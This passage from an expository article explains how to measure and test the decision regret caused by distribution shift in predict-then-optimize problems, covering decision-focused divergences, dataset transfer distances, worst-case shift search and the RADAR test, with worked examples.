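$$\min_{k \ne j} \frac{c^\top (w_{(k)} - w_{(j)})}{\lVert w_{(k)} - w_{(j)} \rVert}.$$

For the driver this is $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$, so any shorter move is harmless, whatever its direction.

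### The smallest regret over all pairings

For a whole population, we also need to know whose costs changed. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (Liu and Liu, 2026) considers people who each receive the best decision for their own costs and keep it when those costs change.

Suppose half of a town's commuters have costs of (10, 12) and take the first road, while the other half have costs of (12, 10) and take the second. A year later, 75% have costs of (10, 12) and 25% have costs of (12, 10), but nobody tracked individual commuters. A commuter on the wrong road loses 2. Only half still take the first road, which is now best for 75%, so at least 25% are on the wrong road and the average regret is at least 0.5. If people's new costs are unrelated to their old ones, half are on the wrong road and the regret is 1. At worst, 75% are on the wrong road and the regret is 1.5.

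Liu and Liu call the lowest of these values the optimistic decision-focused divergence. If $\mu$ is the old distribution of costs, $\nu$ the new one and $\Gamma(\mu, \nu)$ the set of all ways to pair them, it is

$$W(\mu, \nu) = \min_{\gamma \in \Gamma(\mu,\nu)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\left[ y^\top w^*(x) - y^\top w^*(y) \right],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a person's old and new costs. The Wasserstein distance also minimises over pairings, but it charges for the distance between $x$ and $y$ instead of the regret. If we ignore ties, the divergence is zero exactly when each decision is best for the same share of people before and after the shift.

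The divergence depends on the direction of the shift. Keeping the old road has a regret of 3 when the driver's costs change from (10, 11) to (10, 7), but a regret of 1 when they change from (10, 7) to (10, 11). The divergence also violates the triangle inequality. The shift from (10, 11) to (10, 7) has a regret of 3, and the shift from (10, 7) to (100, 70) has none, but the direct shift from (10, 11) to (100, 70) has a regret of 30.

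Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the regret under the worst pairing, which is 1.5 for the commuters. Liu's tutorial calls this the pessimistic divergence, but Liu and Liu now call it the worst-case regret because it can be positive even when the distribution does not change. If every commuter swapped costs with one from the other half, the distribution would stay the same but everyone would be on the wrong road. The true regret lies between the optimistic and worst-case values.

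### Why it needs less data

With 512 people in each sample, a direct calculation has to consider 262,144 pairs. But a person's old costs affect regret only through the decision they led to, so Liu and Liu group people by decision:

1. Solve the decision problem for everyone in the old sample, and count the share of people who receive each decision.
2. Calculate the regret that each of those decisions would cause for each person in the new sample.
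3. Assign the decisions to the new people in the same shares, at the lowest total regret. This is a standard linear programme.

In a test with four decisions, this reduced the number of unknowns to 2,048 and the median solving time from 2.4 seconds to 0.008 seconds, without changing the result.

Grouping also avoids the curse of dimension. When there are many uncertain costs, even a large sample leaves most of the space empty, so two samples from the same distribution look far apart. For the squared Wasserstein distance with $d$ costs, where $d$ is above 4, the general bound on the estimation error falls only as $n^{-2/d}$. With 40 roads, halving that bound would take about a million times as much data. For the decision-focused divergence, the old population reduces to the shares of $K$ decisions, and the error is at most of the order of

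$$B\sqrt{K/n},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible regret. Halving this bound takes four times as much data, however many costs there are.

However, $K$ can be very large. A driver who never turns back has 70 possible routes across a grid of 25 junctions and 48,620 across a grid of 100. If almost everyone receives a different decision, grouping helps little and the bound is weak.

### Stock orders and care plans

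Liu and Liu illustrate the decision-focused divergence with a shop that serves three types of customer, for whom it should order 9, 10 and 11 items respectively. Two changes in the mix of customers had the same total variation distance, 0.167, and the same KL divergence, but their decision-focused divergences were 0.083 and 0.292. A third change added six units to the highest possible demand of each type. Its Wasserstein distance was 8.6, compared with about 2.5 for the other two, but its decision-focused divergence was zero because the best order is the 60th percentile of demand, which stays the same when only the highest demand increases.

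They also used records of patients with Parkinson's disease to compare the estimates with the regret of real individuals. In a simplified problem, each patient received the best of four weekly care plans on day 50 and kept it until day 100. For the 37 patients with records on both dates, the estimates of average regret were as follows:

| How the records are paired | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Following each patient | 0.017 |
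| Optimistic divergence | 0.008 |
| Optimistic divergence with a penalty | 0.014 |
| Closest match by Wasserstein distance | 0.063 |
| Independent pairing | 0.496 |

Independent pairing gave an estimate about 30 times too high, because patients' conditions usually change slowly. The penalized version discourages strong dependence between old and new costs, and a larger penalty moves the estimate towards the independent one. Liu and Liu set the penalty so that the share of patients whose best plan stayed the same matched the true share. They knew that share only because they had followed the patients, so a planner with two unlinked samples would need earlier linked records to do the same.

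Better estimates of regret did not lead to better decisions about when to reassess patients. Every rule based on estimated regret cost more than always reassessing after 50 days when reassessment was cheap, and more than never reassessing when it was expensive.

### Which dataset to borrow from

A planner with little data may want to start from a model trained elsewhere. Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?*, developed a distance between datasets for this purpose. Like the Wasserstein distance, it looks for the cheapest way to pair the cases, but pairing two cases costs

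$$\alpha_X\, d(x, x') + \alpha_Y\, d(y, y') + \alpha_W\, \lvert g(z; y') - g(z'; y') \rvert.$$

Here $x$ is the features, $y$ is the outcomes, $z$ is the best decision given those outcomes, and $g(z; y')$ is the value of decision $z$ when the outcomes are $y'$. The last term is the regret of using the first case's decision in the second case, so the formula adds terms for features and outcomes to Liu and Liu's measure. Like that measure, the formula as written is not symmetric, although Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues treat it as a true distance.

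In one example, a planner uses a linear model to pick the most useful of several resources. A resource's usefulness is $10(x^3 - \gamma x)$, with $\gamma = 0.65$ in the planner's own dataset and $\gamma = 0$ or $1.2$ in the two datasets the planner could borrow. Both are equally far from the planner's dataset when distance is measured only on features and outcomes. But the model trained with $\gamma = 0$ has no regret on the planner's data, while the one trained with $\gamma = 1.2$ has a regret of about 4. The first model learned a rising line and picks the resource with the highest $x$, whereas the second learned a falling line and picks the one with the lowest.

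Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues then trained decision-focused models on many source datasets and checked how well the distance predicted their regret on the target data. As the target dataset grew, the distance with the best weights soon explained more than 60% of the variation in regret. From 30 target cases, it predicted transfer better than a distance that left out decisions. But the researchers chose those weights to maximise the correlation with the results, so 60% is probably too optimistic for a new problem. On the Warcraft maps, the best weights were 0.75 for features, 0.25 for decisions and zero for outcomes. On a stock-ordering problem, adding decisions helped little, because the best order closely follows demand. The distance also predicted transfer poorly for the largest neural network, whose regret varied erratically.

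### Searching for the worst shift

These measures need data from after the shift. Ren and colleagues instead search, before deployment, for the most harmful shift in problems where one decision allocates a resource among a group of people. They let the mix of people in each group and the frequency of each group vary within set limits.

Suppose person $i$ in a group of $n$ has weight $q_i$. The expected regret on a new group drawn with these weights is

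$$\sum_{i_1, \dots, i_n} q_{i_1} q_{i_2} \cdots q_{i_n}\, \ell(i_1, \dots, i_n).$$

The products make this hard to maximise, because the effect of adding one person depends on who else is there. Ren and colleagues scale the loss so that it is at most 1 and then subtract 1, which makes every second derivative zero or negative. The problem then has diminishing returns, in the sense that raising one weight helps less when the others are already higher. This allows them to search with a method called Frank–Wolfe:

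1. Draw groups using the current weights, and calculate the regret of the predictor's decisions for each.
2. Estimate how the expected regret changes with each person's weight.
3. Find the permitted weights that would raise regret most if those rates stayed constant, and take a small step towards them.
4. After repeating this for every group, shift weight towards the groups with the highest regret.

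In comparisons using groups of eight people, the search always found a loss more than 60% as large as the one a general-purpose solver found, and in 87% of comparisons it was more than 80% as large. The search can therefore understate the worst case.

Models used US census data, with each state as a group, to predict people's employment or income, and a planner then chose who would receive limited help. For one set of income models, the shift that most increased classification errors caused only 14% as much loss as the shift that was worst for the allocation. A planner who tested only accuracy would have greatly underestimated how much loss a shift could cause.

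The two kinds of search also gave weight to different people. The worst shifts for squared error contained many people with large forecast errors, including high earners. When the aim was to give money where it would help most, high earners with high predicted incomes got little weight because they were unlikely to receive money anyway. The harm came from people on low incomes losing out to richer people whose incomes were badly underestimated. The worst shift also depended on the allocation rule, so a planner who changes the rule needs to repeat the search.

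### Testing a decision already in use

A planner who has data from after the shift can test for harm directly. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) introduces RADAR, a test for decisions that are costly to change, such as the boundaries of police zones. RADAR tests whether the optimality gap exceeds a tolerance $\tau$. The gap is the expected cost of the current decision minus that of the best decision, both measured under the new conditions.

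The test assumes that we know the general form of the planner's objective but perhaps not how the planner weighs its parts, such as response times against workloads. It has three steps:

1. Find the weights under which the current decision comes closest to being optimal on the old data. This is called inverse optimisation.
2. Split the new data at random into two halves, and use the first half and the estimated weights to find a better decision.
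3. Use the second half to calculate the average difference in cost between the current decision and the new one, $\hat\Delta$.

If the second half contains $m$ cases and the cost differences have standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the test rejects the current decision when

$$\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\hat\Delta - \tau)}{\hat\sigma} > z_{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose a delivery route takes on average 3 minutes longer than the alternative over 100 held-out days, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes and a tolerance of 1 minute. The statistic is $10 \times 2/8 = 2.5$. This exceeds $z_{1-\alpha} = 1.645$, the threshold at the usual 5% level, so a planner using the test would change routes. Without the split, the alternative would look better than it is, because the planner would have chosen it for doing well on the same days.

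Zheng and colleagues compared RADAR with tests for a change in the mean of the data, its whole distribution, or the cost of the current decision. In one experiment, a shop divided its shelves among clothing, footwear and accessories, and images of these products represented demand. A harmless shift swapped some kinds of clothing for others without changing demand for the three groups. A harmful shift changed the best division but had little effect on the cost of the current one. The table shows how often each test rejected the current decision in 50 trials.

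| Shift and size | RADAR | Mean | Distribution | Cost of current decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, 0.3 | 4% | 44% | 90% | 4% |
| Harmless, 0.9 | 6% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Harmful, 0.3 | 14% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Harmful, 0.6 | 38% | 4% | 28% | 10% |
| Harmful, 0.9 | 68% | 14% | 66% | 4% |

RADAR detected the largest harmful shift in about two-thirds of trials, about as often as the distribution test, but it rarely raised a false alarm. The cost test also raised few false alarms, but it missed the harmful shift because the current decision still cost about the same, even though a better one had become available.

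Zheng and colleagues also applied a sequential version of RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from 2011 to 2019. It first raised an alarm in June 2016, whereas an ordinary test for change raised one at every date they checked. The plan that replaced the old zones reduced workload imbalance by 43%, so a better plan existed by 2019. But nobody knows exactly when the old zones became inadequate, so this case cannot confirm that the alarm came at the right time.

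A result below the threshold does not prove that the current decision is still good, since the sample may be too small. Several sets of estimated weights may also explain the old decision. If the gap is above the tolerance for some sets and below it for others, more data from the new conditions will not show whether the current decision is still good.

### Comparing two predictors under a shift

None of these studies tests which training loss works better under a shift. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues measured transfer only for decision-focused models. Ren and colleagues trained models both on the decision task underlying SPO+ and on prediction losses, but in their main results they divided each model type's losses by that type's own worst case, so those results do not show which type did better.

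After a shift, a model can have high regret even when training with the other loss would have done no better. For the firm that accepts or declines offers, the decision-focused and least-squares models both have a regret of 0.67 when a third of the offers are bad. A planner with a tolerance of 0.5 would reject the decision-focused model, but switching to least squares would not lower the regret.

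To choose between two predictors, the planner has to compare their decisions on the same new cases. For each case, the difference in cost is

$$d_i = c_i^\top\big(w_{\text{DFL}}(x_i) - w_{\text{MSE}}(x_i)\big).$$

If the cases are independent, the average of $d_i$ divided by its standard error gives a simple paired test. Only cases where the predictors disagree contribute, so the test may need a large sample if disagreements are rare. It also requires the costs of both decisions, and a driver who records travel times only on the chosen road would not have these.

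If the planner has new forecasts and new costs but cannot match them case by case, Liu and Liu's bounds can sometimes show which of two predictors has lower regret. Treating a predictor's forecasts as the old population and the true costs as the new one gives a lower and an upper limit on its regret. If one predictor's upper limit is below the other's lower limit, the first predictor has lower regret. For the firm, each model leads to a single decision in every case, so its two limits are equal and give its exact regret. For predictors that lead to many different decisions, the ranges will often overlap.

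Before deployment, a planner could adapt Ren and colleagues' search to find the shift that most favours each predictor over the other, measured by the difference in regret. If one predictor had lower regret even under the shift least favourable to it, choosing it would be safe for all the shifts considered, provided the search had found the true worst case. But the search only reweights people already in the data, so it cannot test either predictor on inputs the data doesn't contain.
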